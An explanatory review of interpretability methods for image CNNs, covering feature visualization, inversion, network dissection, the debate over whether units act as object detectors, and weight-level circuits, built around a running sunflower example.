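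Growing receptive fields account for only part of this order, because a late unit could still respond to a plain texture that fills its field.

Olah and colleagues chose which examples to show in their main article, although an appendix shows every unit. Mahendran and Vedaldi avoided choosing by showing the first few units of each layer. In VGG-16, they saw patterns become more complex with depth, more gradually than in shallower networks. They found it hard to give most patterns in late layers a clear meaning, although some resembled objects or parts. The increase in complexity is therefore better supported than the names of the stages.

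A single picture can also suggest the wrong name for a unit. The picture synthesized for one GoogLeNet unit had two eyes and downward curves, and looked like the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then synthesized several pictures at once, with an extra term that rewarded differences between them. Some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so fur texture was a better description. Photographs that excited the unit supported this description, including one of a spoon with a fur-like texture and colour. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. Similarly, a picture full of yellow petals could come from a unit that responds to any long, smooth, yellow surface.

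### A category with no output unit

One can visualize a category from training, such as "daisy", by synthesizing an image that maximizes the category's score before softmax. Olah and colleagues got worse pictures when they maximized the probability after softmax, perhaps because the easiest way to raise that probability is often to lower the other categories' scores.

The network has no sunflower score to maximize, and maximizing its daisy score would at best produce images of daisies, perhaps not whole ones. When Mahendran and Vedaldi maximized the scores for "goose" and "tree frog", they could easily identify parts of the animals, but the parts were fragmented and scrambled.

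A network that was never trained to name sunflowers has no sunflower output to maximize, so researchers can take a target from sunflower photographs instead. They can either reconstruct an image from one photograph's activations or maximize a combination of units that sunflowers tend to excite.

#### Inverting a photograph's activations

Feature inversion searches for a picture that gives the same activations as a chosen photograph. With Φ(x) for all the activations of a layer and Φ₀ for their values on the sunflower photograph, Mahendran and Vedaldi's method minimizes

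C · |Φ(x) − Φ₀|² / |Φ₀|² + R(x)

where R(x) again penalizes unnatural pictures and C sets how closely the activations must match. The search starts from noise and uses no switches, so everything it recovers about the photograph comes through Φ₀. Starting again from different noise shows which details the layer leaves open, because those details change from one picture to the next.

Mahendran and Vedaldi tested the method on 100 ImageNet validation pictures. With a large enough C, the error in the activations stayed between 10% and 20% at every layer of AlexNet. With a suitable C for each layer, the network usually gave more than 80% of the reconstructions the same labels as their originals. They also asked 13 people to compare reconstructions made with no penalty, a weak one and a strong one. People found reconstructions with some penalty easier to understand at every layer tested, and a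 strong penalty helped most at the deepest layers.

The convolutional layers preserved details of the particular red fox in a photograph, although the picture became fuzzier in deeper layers. The fully connected layers produced an arrangement of similar but not identical parts.

The test image most comparable to a sunflower was a piece of abstract art, a kind of pattern that Mahendran and Vedaldi say is absent from the ImageNet training pictures. Reconstructions from deep layers of VGG-16 kept its overall texture, but the number and direction of the edges and the colours of the patches varied between attempts. A reconstructed sunflower might likewise have convincing petals in the wrong number or places.

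How much a recognizable petal would prove depends on how many numbers the method took from the photograph. A 224-pixel colour picture contains 150,528 numbers:

| Target in VGG-16 | Numbers taken from photographs | Compared with the pixels of one picture |
|---|---|---|
| All activations at conv3_3 | 802,816 | 5.3 times as many |
| All activations at conv5_3 | 100,352 | 67% |
| All activations at fc7, the second fully connected layer | 4,096 | 2.7% |
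| A direction across the units of conv5_3 | 512 | 0.3% |

Reconstructing a clear sunflower from conv3_3 activations would reveal little about what the network has learned, because those activations could hold a nearly complete copy of the photograph. At conv5_3, the activations still preserve the flower's layout on a 14-by-14 grid. Recovering petals from fc7 would be more informative because that layer can preserve far less of the photograph, but it would show only that the layer as a whole preserves petals, not that any single unit responds to them. Reconstructing the same photograph from the activations of a network with random weights would show how much survives without training.

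#### Maximizing a direction

The other approach keeps much less of the photographs. A direction in a layer is a list of weights, one for each unit, and the search maximizes the weighted sum of the units' activations. *Feature Visualization* treats a single unit as a special case of a direction, with a weight of 1 for that unit and 0 for the rest.

A sunflower direction has one number for each conv5_3 unit, which is the unit's average activation over all positions in many sunflower photographs minus its average over other photographs. If three units average 6, 3 and 1 on sunflowers, and 2, 3 and 4 on the other photographs, the direction is (4, 0, −3). A synthesized picture with activations of 5, 10 and 0 scores 4 × 5 + 0 × 10 − 3 × 0 = 20. If the third unit's activation rises to 4, the score falls to 8.

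The result depends heavily on the comparison photographs. If they show indoor objects, the direction may include leaves and sky. If they show daisies, the subtraction removes much of what the two flowers share, perhaps including the petals, and leaves yellow and the dark disk. A mixed set of outdoor photographs without flowers would be better for studying petals.

The direction's 512 weights contain no pixels or layout. If petals appear around a disk, their shape and arrangement must come mainly from what the network learned, with some influence from the penalty. The photographs determine which of the network's features are combined. The direction is therefore better evidence than inversion that features learned from other categories can together specify a sunflower, but it doesn't show that the network uses that combination when it processes a real sunflower.

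Images synthesized for random directions are a useful control because they often look meaningful too, though less often than those for single units, according to Olah and colleagues. A sunflower direction should also respond to sunflower photographs that weren't used to find it. If it doesn't, it may reflect something particular to the original photographs, such as a blue sky.

Other researchers choose directions differently. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) adds up, with equal weight, the activations of units that contributed to a prediction. *SALVE* (2025) synthesizes a picture for a feature from a sparse autoencoder instead of for a unit. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned features.

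Mahendran and Vedaldi synthesized images they call caricatures, which excite something close to a direction. They used the positive activations of one photograph as weights, keeping their positions, and started the search from that photograph. With a photograph of a fox, the head became exaggerated at the last convolutional layer, and several extra fox heads appeared in the background at the fully connected layers. A sunflower caricature might show which patterns a layer responds to, but the starting photograph would already contain petals.

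### Whether the pictures help people predict a unit

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people can tell from such pictures what a unit responds to. In each trial, participants saw nine reference pictures that strongly excited a unit of Inception V1 and nine that excited it very little. They then chose which of two new ImageNet photographs would excite it strongly. Some trials used references synthesized with Olah and colleagues' method, and others used photographs.

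In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthesized references and 92% of the time with photographs. Guessing would give 50%, and people with no references did little better. Correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment, 23 participants scored 72% with synthesized references and 91% with photographs. When participants saw only one strongly exciting reference, these scores fell to 64% and 73%.

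Experience with convolutional networks made no significant difference. The results were also similar whether the units were chosen for being easy to understand or drawn at random, so careful selection of published examples is unlikely to explain them.

The percentages are probably near the best people can achieve, because the two new photographs came from opposite ends of the unit's range. Photographic references may also have had an advantage, since they resemble the photographs in the question. Borowski and colleagues reply that testing with photographs is right because people want to explain how networks process ordinary photographs.

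In ImageNet photographs, petals often appear with leaves, so someone who mistakes a petal unit for a leaf unit could still choose correctly in Borowski and colleagues' test. Olah and colleagues' main argument for synthesis is that it separates what causes an activation from what merely occurs with it. The test barely measures this advantage, because the reference photographs and the new ones came from the same collection. In a fairer test, participants would choose between a sunflower head without leaves and a bunch of leaves without a flower.

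### Networks altered to show the wrong picture

Even a clear and convincing synthesized image can be unrelated to how a unit responds to photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built networks in which this happens.

They called their first method a fooling circuit. In one example, it makes a new unit A respond to feathers in photographs but produce a doughnut under activation maximization. F is an existing feather unit and D an existing doughnut unit. E is a small added classifier that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesized picture. With a very large constant k, the wiring amounts to

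B = ReLU(D − k · E)

C = ReLU(F − k · (1 − E))

A = B + C

Suppose k is 1,000. For a photograph of a feather, let F be 8, D be 0 and E be 1. Then B is 0 and C is 8, so A is 8. During synthesis, E is 0. If D is 3 and F is 2, then B is 3 and C is 0, so A is 3. The gradient now passes only through the doughnut unit, D, so the search produces an image of a doughnut.

Geirhos and his co-authors added such circuits to every output unit of Inception V1 and could make the image synthesized for one unit look like another unit's. With a small change to the circuit, they could produce a chosen image instead, such as the Mona Lisa. The classifier occasionally made mistakes, which lowered the network's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%.

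Their second method needs no classifier. It works because synthesized pictures usually excite units far more than photographs do. They gave each unit in one layer of ResNet-50 an extra filter, with a strongly negative bias that kept the filter at zero on ordinary photographs. During synthesis the activation rose high enough to switch the extra filter on, and that filter then determined the picture. The images synthesized for all 512 units in the layer were nearly identical, and the network's accuracy did not change.

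There is no reason to think that VGG-16's developers hid anything in this way, but the second method suggests a simple precaution, which is to compare the activation from a synthesized picture with the highest activation from any photograph. If a synthesized petal picture gives an activation of 200 and no photograph has taken the unit above 40, no real sunflower will produce the conditions in that picture.

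#### The same test on an ordinary network

Geirhos and colleagues also looked for the problem in an unaltered Inception V1. They synthesized a picture for each output category, ran it through the network and compared the activations it produced at every layer with those produced by photographs. They scaled similarity so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs from the same category and 0 meant as similar as two from different categories.

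The scores were close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, where photographs of cats were about as similar to a synthesized cat as to photographs of flowers or pizzas. Similarity rose only in the last third. This is a serious problem for using synthesized images to study composition, because a synthesized daisy might excite the daisy output through a different combination of textures and parts than a photographed daisy does.

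The test covers only output units, for which the correct category is known, so it doesn't directly assess a picture made for a petal unit halfway up the network. Photographs of the same category also tend to share backgrounds, and the score counts this as similarity. A picture of an aeroplane without the sky behind it would therefore score lower, although leaving out the sky might be correct.

Activation maximization at best finds a function's highest value, and Geirhos and colleagues also show mathematically that knowing even the highest and lowest values reveals very little about the rest. If two units both reach 12 on the same picture and 0 on another, one could still give 11 for a sunflower and the other 1. Without further knowledge, the safest prediction is 6, which can be wrong by half the range. They prove that no method of interpreting the pictures can guarantee a more accurate prediction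 for neural networks in general, or even for convex functions.

This result concerns what the pictures can guarantee, not how often they mislead in practice. Borowski and colleagues' participants did much better than chance with synthesized pictures, so trained units evidently behave more predictably than they would in the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues still consider the pictures useful for exploring a network, but advise against using them to confirm a hypothesis. They recommend combining the pictures with photographs and other methods, though they note that a determined developer could manipulate the choice of photographs too.

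### Matching photographs instead of maximizing

Because of these problems, some newer methods no longer seek the highest activation. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) synthesizes pictures whose activations have the same spread of values as those of real photographs. The references for a category are photographs from that category, while those for a unit inside the network are patches of photographs that excite it strongly.

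VITAL matches values by rank. Suppose a unit's feature map has four positions, with values 0, 9, 8 and 7 for the synthesized picture and 1, 0, 5 and 2 for the reference. The method pulls the highest value, 9, towards the reference's highest value, 5. It also pulls 8 towards 2 and 7 towards 1, and leaves 0 alone. This prevents the preferred pattern from filling every position, but lets it appear in different positions than in the reference.

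For units inside the network, VITAL also weights each activation by its estimated contribution to the unit under study. For example, grass may appear in many photographs that excite a beak unit without contributing to that unit's activation. The weighting helps keep grass out of the synthesized image.

Görgün and her co-authors tested whether CLIP, a separate network that matches pictures with text, could name the category from a synthesized picture. For pictures made from a ResNet-50, CLIP was right 66.6% of the time with VITAL, 12.9% with MACO and 6.7% with Olah and colleagues' method, compared with 69.1% for real photographs. MACO, a 2023 method, fixes the strength of each wave in the picture and adjusts only its position. In a separate test, 58 participants also rated VITAL's pictures higher and described them more accurately. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that complex spatial arrangements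 remain difficult.

VITAL could easily produce a sunflower from a network with no sunflower output, using sunflower photographs as references. But the photographs would then supply the statistics for each chosen layer, so petals in the result could just reflect the photographs. VITAL would probably also do well on Geirhos and colleagues' similarity test, because it optimizes for something close to what the test measures. A safer way to study composition would be to use daisies and other training flowers as references for a petal unit, then check whether the unit responds to real sunflowers.

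Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, still count VITAL among the methods that can depart too far from natural pictures. They propose to draw many pictures instead of searching for one. If p(x) is the probability of a picture among natural images and s(x) is the activation of a feature, their method aims to draw pictures with probability proportional to

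p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

where a larger β gives more weight to strong activations. Suppose 10% of natural pictures give an activation of 2, and the rest give 0. With β at 1, the share of strongly activating pictures rises to about 45%. The rest remain in the sample, and natural pictures stay more likely than noise. Zhou and colleagues prove that no other set of probabilities reaches the same average activation while staying closer to natural images, as measured by a standard quantity called KL divergence.

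Their argument also applies to collections of photographs that activate the unit above a fixed threshold, which can consist largely of pictures that barely pass it. In a two-dimensional simulation, removing everything below a threshold shifted the distribution by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, while their weighting reached the same average activation with a shift of 0.31.

To draw pictures, the method needs a diffusion model, an image generator trained on photographs. Those photographs may well have included sunflowers, even if the training images of the network under study did not. Setting β to zero, or replacing the petal feature with an unrelated one, would show how often the generator draws petals anyway.

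## Units that detect things the network was never asked to name

ImageNet's 1,000 categories don't include "petal", so a petal unit can form only if training also produces detectors for things that have no label. Several groups have looked for such units by recording how units in trained networks respond to thousands of photographs. They found many candidates, though a later study disputes that these units are selective enough to count as detectors.

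### Objects in a network trained on scenes

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied a network with AlexNet's design trained on Places, a set of 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories such as bedroom and art gallery. None of the labels named an object, but bedrooms usually contain beds, so a unit that responded to beds would help the network recognize bedrooms.

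To test whether the network relied on objects, researchers used photographs in which people had outlined every object. They removed the objects one by one, always choosing the one that mattered least to the score for the correct scene, until the network got the scene wrong. The bed was among the last things left in 87% of the bedrooms, compared with 28% for walls and 21% for windows.

Zhou and colleagues then ran an occlusion test like Zeiler and Fergus's on single units. They placed a small patch in about 5,000 different positions on each of the photographs that activated a unit most. In the last pooling layer, the region that affected a unit's response was 72 pixels wide on average, although the theoretical receptive field was 195. Crowd workers then looked at the 60 photographs that activated each unit most, with the important region marked. They named the common theme, crossed out photographs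 that didn't fit, and said whether the theme was a colour, a texture, a surface, an object part, an object or a scene. A unit's precision is the share of the 60 photographs that fit. About 60% of the units in each layer passed the 75% precision threshold that the researchers set.

Of the 256 units in the last pooling layer, 141 detected objects. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, with each lamp unit responding most strongly to one type of lamp. A network of the same design trained on ImageNet had fewer units that detected objects and more that detected parts of objects. Fifteen of its units responded to dogs, which make up many of ImageNet's categories.

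Units tended to detect objects that helped distinguish the labels. Across object types, the number of units detecting an object had a correlation of 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which that object was the most useful clue, but only 0.54 with how often it appeared in scene photographs. This suggests that petal units are less likely to form in a network trained on ImageNet, which has very few flower categories, because they would help with far fewer labels than units for dogs' ears.

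### Scoring a unit by overlap

Asking people about every unit is slow, and the 60 strongest photographs say nothing about the rest. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, replaced the crowd workers with a calculation. It uses Broden, a collection of photographs with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to parts, objects and scenes. For most concepts, people marked the exact pixels, while software assigned the colours. The method, called network dissection, has four steps:

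1. Run every photograph through the network and collect the unit's feature maps.
2. Find the value that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the labelled picture, and mark the pixels above that value.
4. Compare the marked pixels with the labelled pixels for each concept.

The score for unit k and concept c is the intersection over union, or IoU, the same kind of overlap score that Mahendran and Vedaldi gave their cut-outs:

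IoU(k, c) = Σ |M(k) ∩ L(c)| / Σ |M(k) ∪ L(c)|

Here M(k) is the set of pixels marked for the unit, L(c) is the set labelled with the concept, ∩ means "in both", ∪ means "in either", and the bars mean the number of pixels in a set. A unit counts as a detector for its best-scoring concept if the score exceeds 0.04.

The following numbers, invented for a petal-like unit, show how lenient that cut-off is:

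| Photograph | Petal pixels | Pixels marked for the unit | In both | In either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow tulips | 9,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 10,500 |
| White daisies | 6,000 | 0 | 0 | 6,000 |
| Yellow taxi | 0 | 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Total | 15,000 | 5,500 | 1,500 | 19,000 |

The IoU is 1,500 / 19,000, or about 0.08, twice the cut-off. But the unit covers only a tenth of the petal area and misses the daisies, and 73% of the area it marks isn't petals, so "yellow" might well describe it better than "petal".

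The method can also miss a good unit. Step 2 marks 0.5% of positions for every unit, however rare its concept is. If petals covered 0.01% of the collection and every photograph counted toward the score, even a unit that responded more strongly to every petal pixel than to anything else would mark fifty times too much area and could score no higher than 0.02. Zhou and colleagues reduce this problem by counting only photographs that have labels of the same kind as the concept, such as part labels. They also note that dissection misses concepts without a label in Broden, very specific ones such as the leg of a wooden stool, and any concept that several units represent together.

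The threshold affects the labels too. One unit responded to paintings and another to horses, but at a looser threshold the best match for both was the colour brown. Raters judged that 71% of the automatic labels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer fitted the unit's strongest image patches, but only 37% in the first layer. For labels written by people, the figures were 91% and 82%.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the matches were meaningful, since a random mixture of units might also overlap with one of more than a thousand concepts. They rotated the layer, which turned each of AlexNet's 256 last-layer units into a random mixture of all the old ones without losing information. After they retrained the layers above, accuracy was 51.7% with the rotated units and 51.9% with the originals, but the number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. Training therefore tends to line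 up single units with concepts people recognize, even though the network could classify about as well without this.

### The aeroplane unit in VGG-16

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied a revised version of the method to VGG-16, trained on 365 scene categories from Places. They marked the top 1% of positions instead of 0.5% and kept the 4% cut-off. They also replaced human outlines with a segmentation network, which assigns concepts to pixels automatically. This let them test 1,825 concepts, but the segmentation network's outlines were rough, with an average IoU of 23.4% for objects and 28.8% for parts.

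At conv5_3, units matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, at conv5_1, they matched only 28 kinds of object but 25 parts, the most of any layer. We would expect more parts in the earlier layer and more objects in the later one if the network assembled objects from parts. But the difference of three parts is small, and "part" here includes the top, bottom, left and right halves of objects, which are hardly natural building blocks.

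Unit 150 of conv5_3 matched aeroplanes with an IoU of 9.0%. None of the network's labels was "airplane". Five scene categories, such as airfield and hangar, relate to aviation, but their photographs don't always contain a plane. Bau and colleagues then tested the unit on ImageNet photographs, which the network had not seen. They classified a photograph as an aeroplane if the unit's highest value in it exceeded 23.4. This rule reached 85.6% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of aeroplanes above the threshold and the share of other photographs below it. Guessing would give 50%.

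This is good evidence that a unit can learn to detect an object without being given its label, and can respond to it in photographs from another source. It is weaker evidence about sunflowers, because the Places photographs used to train the network contained plenty of aeroplanes.

#### Removing the units that matter most

To find out whether the network uses such units, Bau and colleagues set one conv5_3 unit at a time to zero and measured how well the network could still tell one scene category from all the others. For "ski resort", the four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four cut balanced accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%. Accuracy over all 365 categories fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

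They repeated this for every category. Removing a category's 20 most important units lowered accuracy on that category to 53.0% on average, close to guessing. When they kept only those 20 and removed the other 492, accuracy fell by an average of 3.6%. They ranked the units on training photographs and measured accuracy on different ones, so the ranking isn't a fluke of the test set.

The ski-resort score depends on snow, mountain, house and tree units, which resembles composition one level above petals and flowers. But the researchers chose the 20 units by how much damage removing them caused, whatever their labels, so the drop confirms only that a few units carry most of the information about each scene. The evidence for the labels is still the overlap (IoU) scores. Labels and importance are linked, since units that were important to many categories also tended to have higher IoU scores.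 None of these results tests whether the network uses the arrangement of objects, because it could add up evidence for snow and trees regardless of where they are.

#### Training without labels

The training task strongly affects which units appear. Zhou and colleagues dissected networks that had learned without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs or by predicting the sounds that go with a video frame. These networks had many texture units but relatively few object units. A network that learned to colour in black-and-white photographs had almost no colour units, because its input never included colour.

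Still, units that match objects can form without labels. Bau and colleagues also dissected a generator, a network that had learned to draw pictures by imitating unlabelled photographs of kitchens. One of its middle layers had 19 units that matched objects and 41 that matched parts of objects. Parts are more useful to a generator, which has to draw oven doors and chair legs, than to a network that only has to name the room.

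### Flowers and faces

MIT CSAIL's *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* labels every unit in a conv5 layer, including unit 43, which it labels "flower" with an IoU of 0.06. Its unit numbers match those of the AlexNet that Zhou and colleagues trained on Places. A second list with many of the same labels, MIT CSAIL's *102/256 units covering 64 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, gives unit 43 the same label and score. Scene categories don't include flowers, just as ImageNet's categories don't include petals, so the unit presumably formed because flowers help to identify gardens and similar places.

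"Petal" does not appear in the full list. Only four of the labels above the cut-off are for parts (wheel, crosswalk, head and seat cushion), and each unit gets only its best-matching label, so a unit that responded to petals might be listed under "flower", "plant" or a texture. Unit 43's IoU of 0.06 is low enough that the unit could be responding to any small, bright patches against green.

The best-known case in an ImageNet network is a face unit. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, built a program that shows every feature map of a network live as it processes webcam video. In their network, which was nearly identical to AlexNet, unit 151 of conv5 responded to human faces and kept responding when people moved, turned or changed the lighting. It also responded to the faces of a cat and of lions, although the nine training photographs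 that activated it most all showed humans. ImageNet has no face category, but many of its photographs contain faces, and Yosinski and colleagues suggest that the network learned to detect them because they provide partial information that is useful for naming other things.

They also saw units on conv4 and conv5 that responded to text, fruit and flowers. These observations came from watching the screen, without scores or counts, so they are best treated as leads. But unlike the Places results, they come from a network trained on the same 1,000 categories as the VGG-16 in the sunflower procedure.

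The nine photographs that most strongly activated unit 2 of conv5 suggested that it detected dog faces, but in the webcam test it also responded to flowers on a blanket. A unit that responds to several unrelated patterns is called polysemantic. The top nine photographs alone would have given no reason to test this unit on a sunflower, and a tester who tried only flowers might have called it a flower detector. Sparse autoencoders are one attempt to separate such mixed responses into distinct features.

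When nothing in the webcam's view belonged to a known category, tiny changes in the image, even camera noise, caused large swings in the output probabilities. The fully connected layers were similarly unstable, but conv5 was much steadier. So for a sunflower, the convolutional layers are a better place to look than the network's final output, and averaging over several slightly different photographs would be sensible.

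### How selective a detector has to be

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, argue that these units should not be called object detectors. They recorded how AlexNet's units responded to 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. Unit 1199 in the first fully connected layer looked like a monarch butterfly detector, because 59 of the 60 photographs that activated it most strongly showed monarchs. Its precision was therefore 98%, far above the 75% that Zhou and colleagues required in 2014.

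But the set contained 1,241 monarchs, so those 59 were only 5% of them, and 72 monarchs did not activate the unit at all. A lower threshold catches more butterflies and also more of everything else. Gale and colleagues looked for the best compromise with a measure called informedness:

informedness = share of monarchs above the threshold + share of other photographs below it − 1

The unit's best score was high, at 0.82, but the paper reports that over 99% of the photographs above that threshold did not show a monarch.

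Monarch is an ImageNet category, so this case is more about how to measure selectivity than about how networks learn unlabelled things. Their test of "bus" units is more relevant. They tested the units that network dissection had labelled "bus" in three networks on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, including 300 of buses. A unit with no preference for buses would have, on average, about 0.3 bus photographs among the 100 that activated it most strongly.

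| Network | Trained on | "Bus" units | Buses in the top 100, for the unit with the highest IoU | Buses in the top 100, for the best unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Places | 7 | 45 and 53 (two units tied) | 53 |
| GoogLeNet | Places | 17 | 27 | 41 |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 25 | 0 | 58 |

No unit reached 75. The last row is the most damaging for network dissection, since the unit with the best overlap score had no buses in its top 100. Some photographs counted as misses may show a bus even though they are labelled "traffic light", but that can hardly explain a score of zero.

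#### What survives the objection

The two camps disagree less about the units than their conclusions suggest. Balanced accuracy is informedness plus 1, divided by 2, so the monarch unit's informedness of 0.82 is a balanced accuracy of 91%. Gale and colleagues use this unit as a cautionary example, yet its balanced accuracy is higher than the aeroplane unit's (85.6%).

Much of the gap comes from how rare each category is. ImageNet has two aeroplane categories among 1,000. Suppose the aeroplane unit responds to 85.6% of aeroplane photographs and, wrongly, to 14.4% of the others. Given 1,000 photographs, one from each category, it would respond on average to 1.7 of the 2 aeroplanes and to about 144 of the 998 others. Only about 1% of its responses would be to aeroplanes, even though it separates the two groups fairly well.

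So Gale and colleagues are right that a strong response from one of these units is poor evidence that the object is there. The claim that training produces units with a clear preference for unlabelled objects is much better supported. In the Places-trained VGG-16, the two best bus units averaged 132 and 158 on buses, but only 16 and 15 on other photographs. Gale and colleagues accept that some units respond to features that occur more often in one category than in others, and call the exact standard for "object detector" a matter of terminology. Bau, Zhou and colleagues, who invented dissection, were also cautious, and their *Network Dissection* project page describes interpretable units as "just a hint" about how networks represent things.

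A preference may be enough for composition, because the next layer adds up the responses of many units. If three units were each as good as the aeroplane unit and made independent mistakes, each response would multiply the odds of an aeroplane by 0.856 / 0.144, or about 5.9. All three together would multiply the odds by about 210, raising the probability from 0.2% to about 30%. Real units make overlapping mistakes, so the gain would be smaller, but a network has hundreds of units. A layer could therefore represent petals quite well even if no single unit were a good petal detector.

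Candidate petal units in VGG-16 therefore need testing on more than sunflowers. Each unit's threshold should be fixed on the training flowers, and the test set should also include an equal number of yellow taxis, lemons and striped cushions. The results should give the share of sunflowers and the share of other photographs that activate the unit above its threshold. A unit that responded to 80% of the sunflowers and 60% of the other photographs would have a balanced accuracy of only 60%, even if its top nine photographs looked convincing.

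## Tracing the connections from one layer to the next

A unit that responds to petals may build that response from simpler features, such as petal edges. Its weights help show whether it does, because they determine how much each unit in the layer below adds to or subtracts from its value. A petal unit in VGG-16 would have thousands of weights, so it is easier to start with an invented unit that has only two.

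### A petal from two edges, a flower from eight petals

Suppose one layer has a unit L for edges that bulge to the left, like an opening bracket, and a unit R for edges that bulge to the right, like a closing bracket. A petal unit in the next layer takes L from the left side of its window and R from the right side:

p = ReLU(L + R − 1)

On a petal where L is 0.9 and R is 0.8, p is 0.7. With only the left edge present, the sum is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and ReLU turns it into 0.

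A flower-head unit higher up combines eight petal values, from eight places around a centre, with D, the response of a unit for the grainy texture of the disc:

h = ReLU(mean of eight p + D − 1)

| Picture | Mean of eight p | D | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunflower | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Daisy | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Sunflower with four petals missing | 0.35 | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| Petals without a disc | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
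| Disc without petals | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Electric fan with a mesh hub | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The daisy and the sunflower both activate h because both have curved petals around a grainy disc, and neither formula contains a weight for colour. Training on daisies could produce these units, which would then respond to the first sunflower the network processed and, more weakly, to the fan.

The petal unit could also have a third input, W, for white surfaces, and a lower bias, so that p = ReLU(L + R + W − 2). A daisy petal with 0.9 for all three inputs gives 0.7. A sunflower petal has no white, so W is 0 and the unit outputs 0. Training could produce either version, and we could tell which by inspecting the weights from colour units, before testing the network on a sunflower.

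The weights alone don't determine whether a unit needs both edges. That also depends on how strongly the lower units respond to ordinary photographs. The example keeps all values between 0 and 1, but ReLU has no upper limit, and a left edge with a value of 1.8 would activate the first petal unit on its own.

The example also has to fit the network's geometry. In VGG-16, a conv4_1 unit has a three-by-three window over positions 8 pixels apart, so the window's left and right columns are 16 pixels apart. A petal on the 180-pixel sunflower is also 16 pixels wide, and conv4_1 is the first layer whose receptive field can hold a whole petal. VGG-16 could not combine all eight petals into a flower head in one step, because the middle of each petal is 65 pixels from the centre of the disc and a conv5 window reaches only 16 pixels to each side. It would have to go through intermediate features, such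 as an arc of petals next to a piece of disc.

### Curves, dog heads and cars in InceptionV1

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) looked for arrangements like these in the trained weights of InceptionV1, the network whose synthesized pictures ran from edges to whole objects. They call a set of connected features and the weights between them a circuit. Their most thoroughly studied case is a family of curve units in the layer mixed3b. Each unit responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels at one orientation, and together they cover every orientation.

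Most of the input to these units comes from simpler curve and line units in the layer below. A five-by-five grid of weights connects each simple curve unit to each mixed3b unit. When both units detect curves in the same orientation, the large positive weights form a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The mixed3b unit therefore adds up the responses to short curves at the places where they would lie along a longer one. Simple units for the opposite orientation have negative weights at the same places. The whole pattern of weights rotates with the orientation that each mixed3b unit detects.

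The network combines features in a similar way before and after this step. In the third convolutional layer, units for tiny curves join short edges end to end, and in the next layer, units for small circles combine those curves. The mixed3b curve units feed units for larger circles, spirals and surfaces that look three-dimensional.

Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that the curve units detect curves. Four rely on how the units respond, for example to drawn curves and rotated photographs, as did the evidence in earlier sections. The other three rely on the weights: the inputs make sense as a way to detect curves, later units use their output to detect curved shapes, and a person can write the same algorithm by hand. *Curve Circuits* (2021) does this last step, describing a hand-built network whose curve units respond much like the learned ones to drawn curves of many radii and orientations.

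The hand-built network shows that this arrangement of weights is enough to detect curves. It is weaker evidence that the arrangement fully explains how InceptionV1 detects them, because the curve units there also have many smaller weights whose role nobody has explained. A small weight can matter if the unit behind it is very active. For example, a weight of 0.1 and a value of 4 contribute 0.4, while a weight of 0.5 and a value of 0.1 contribute only 0.05. *Curve Detectors* claims a causal link because synthesizing a picture to excite one of these units produces a curve. This links the picture to the unit but does not test the layer in between.

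#### Heads that face left or right

ImageNet has more than a hundred dog categories, and InceptionV1 has many units for dog heads. Over several layers, one set of units handles heads facing left and another handles heads facing right, and each set has negative weights to the other. A later unit then responds to either. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases". With l and r as the evidence for a head facing left and right, a simplified version is

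head = ReLU(l − r) + ReLU(r − l)

A dog facing left, with l at 0.9 and r at 0.1, scores 0.8, and so does its mirror image. A jumble of eyes, fur and snouts, with l and r both at 0.8, scores 0. If the unit added l and r instead, the jumble would score 1.6 and the dog only 1.0.

The positions of the weights support this account. A unit that detects a head with a neck takes input about the head only from the correct side. Olah and colleagues planned to test the circuit by editing its weights, but they report no result in the essay.

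Detecting a flower requires something similar, because the petals around a disc point in every direction. The eight values in the invented flower-head unit would have to come from petal units with different orientations, or from a single unit that already combined those orientations.

#### A car from wheels and windows

A unit in mixed4c, a later layer, responds to cars. It has positive weights from window features at the top of its filter and from wheel features at the bottom. Of the documented circuits, this one is most like the flower head because it combines recognizable parts in particular places. These weights don't show whether the network's final label depends on that arrangement.

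#### No documented petal circuit

*Zoom In* doesn't describe a circuit for petals or flower heads, and nobody seems to have published one since. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows every unit from layer 3a to layer 5b of the same network, so it would be a sensible place to look for candidates. It has few captions, though, and a researcher who found a flower-like picture there would still have to trace the unit's weights.

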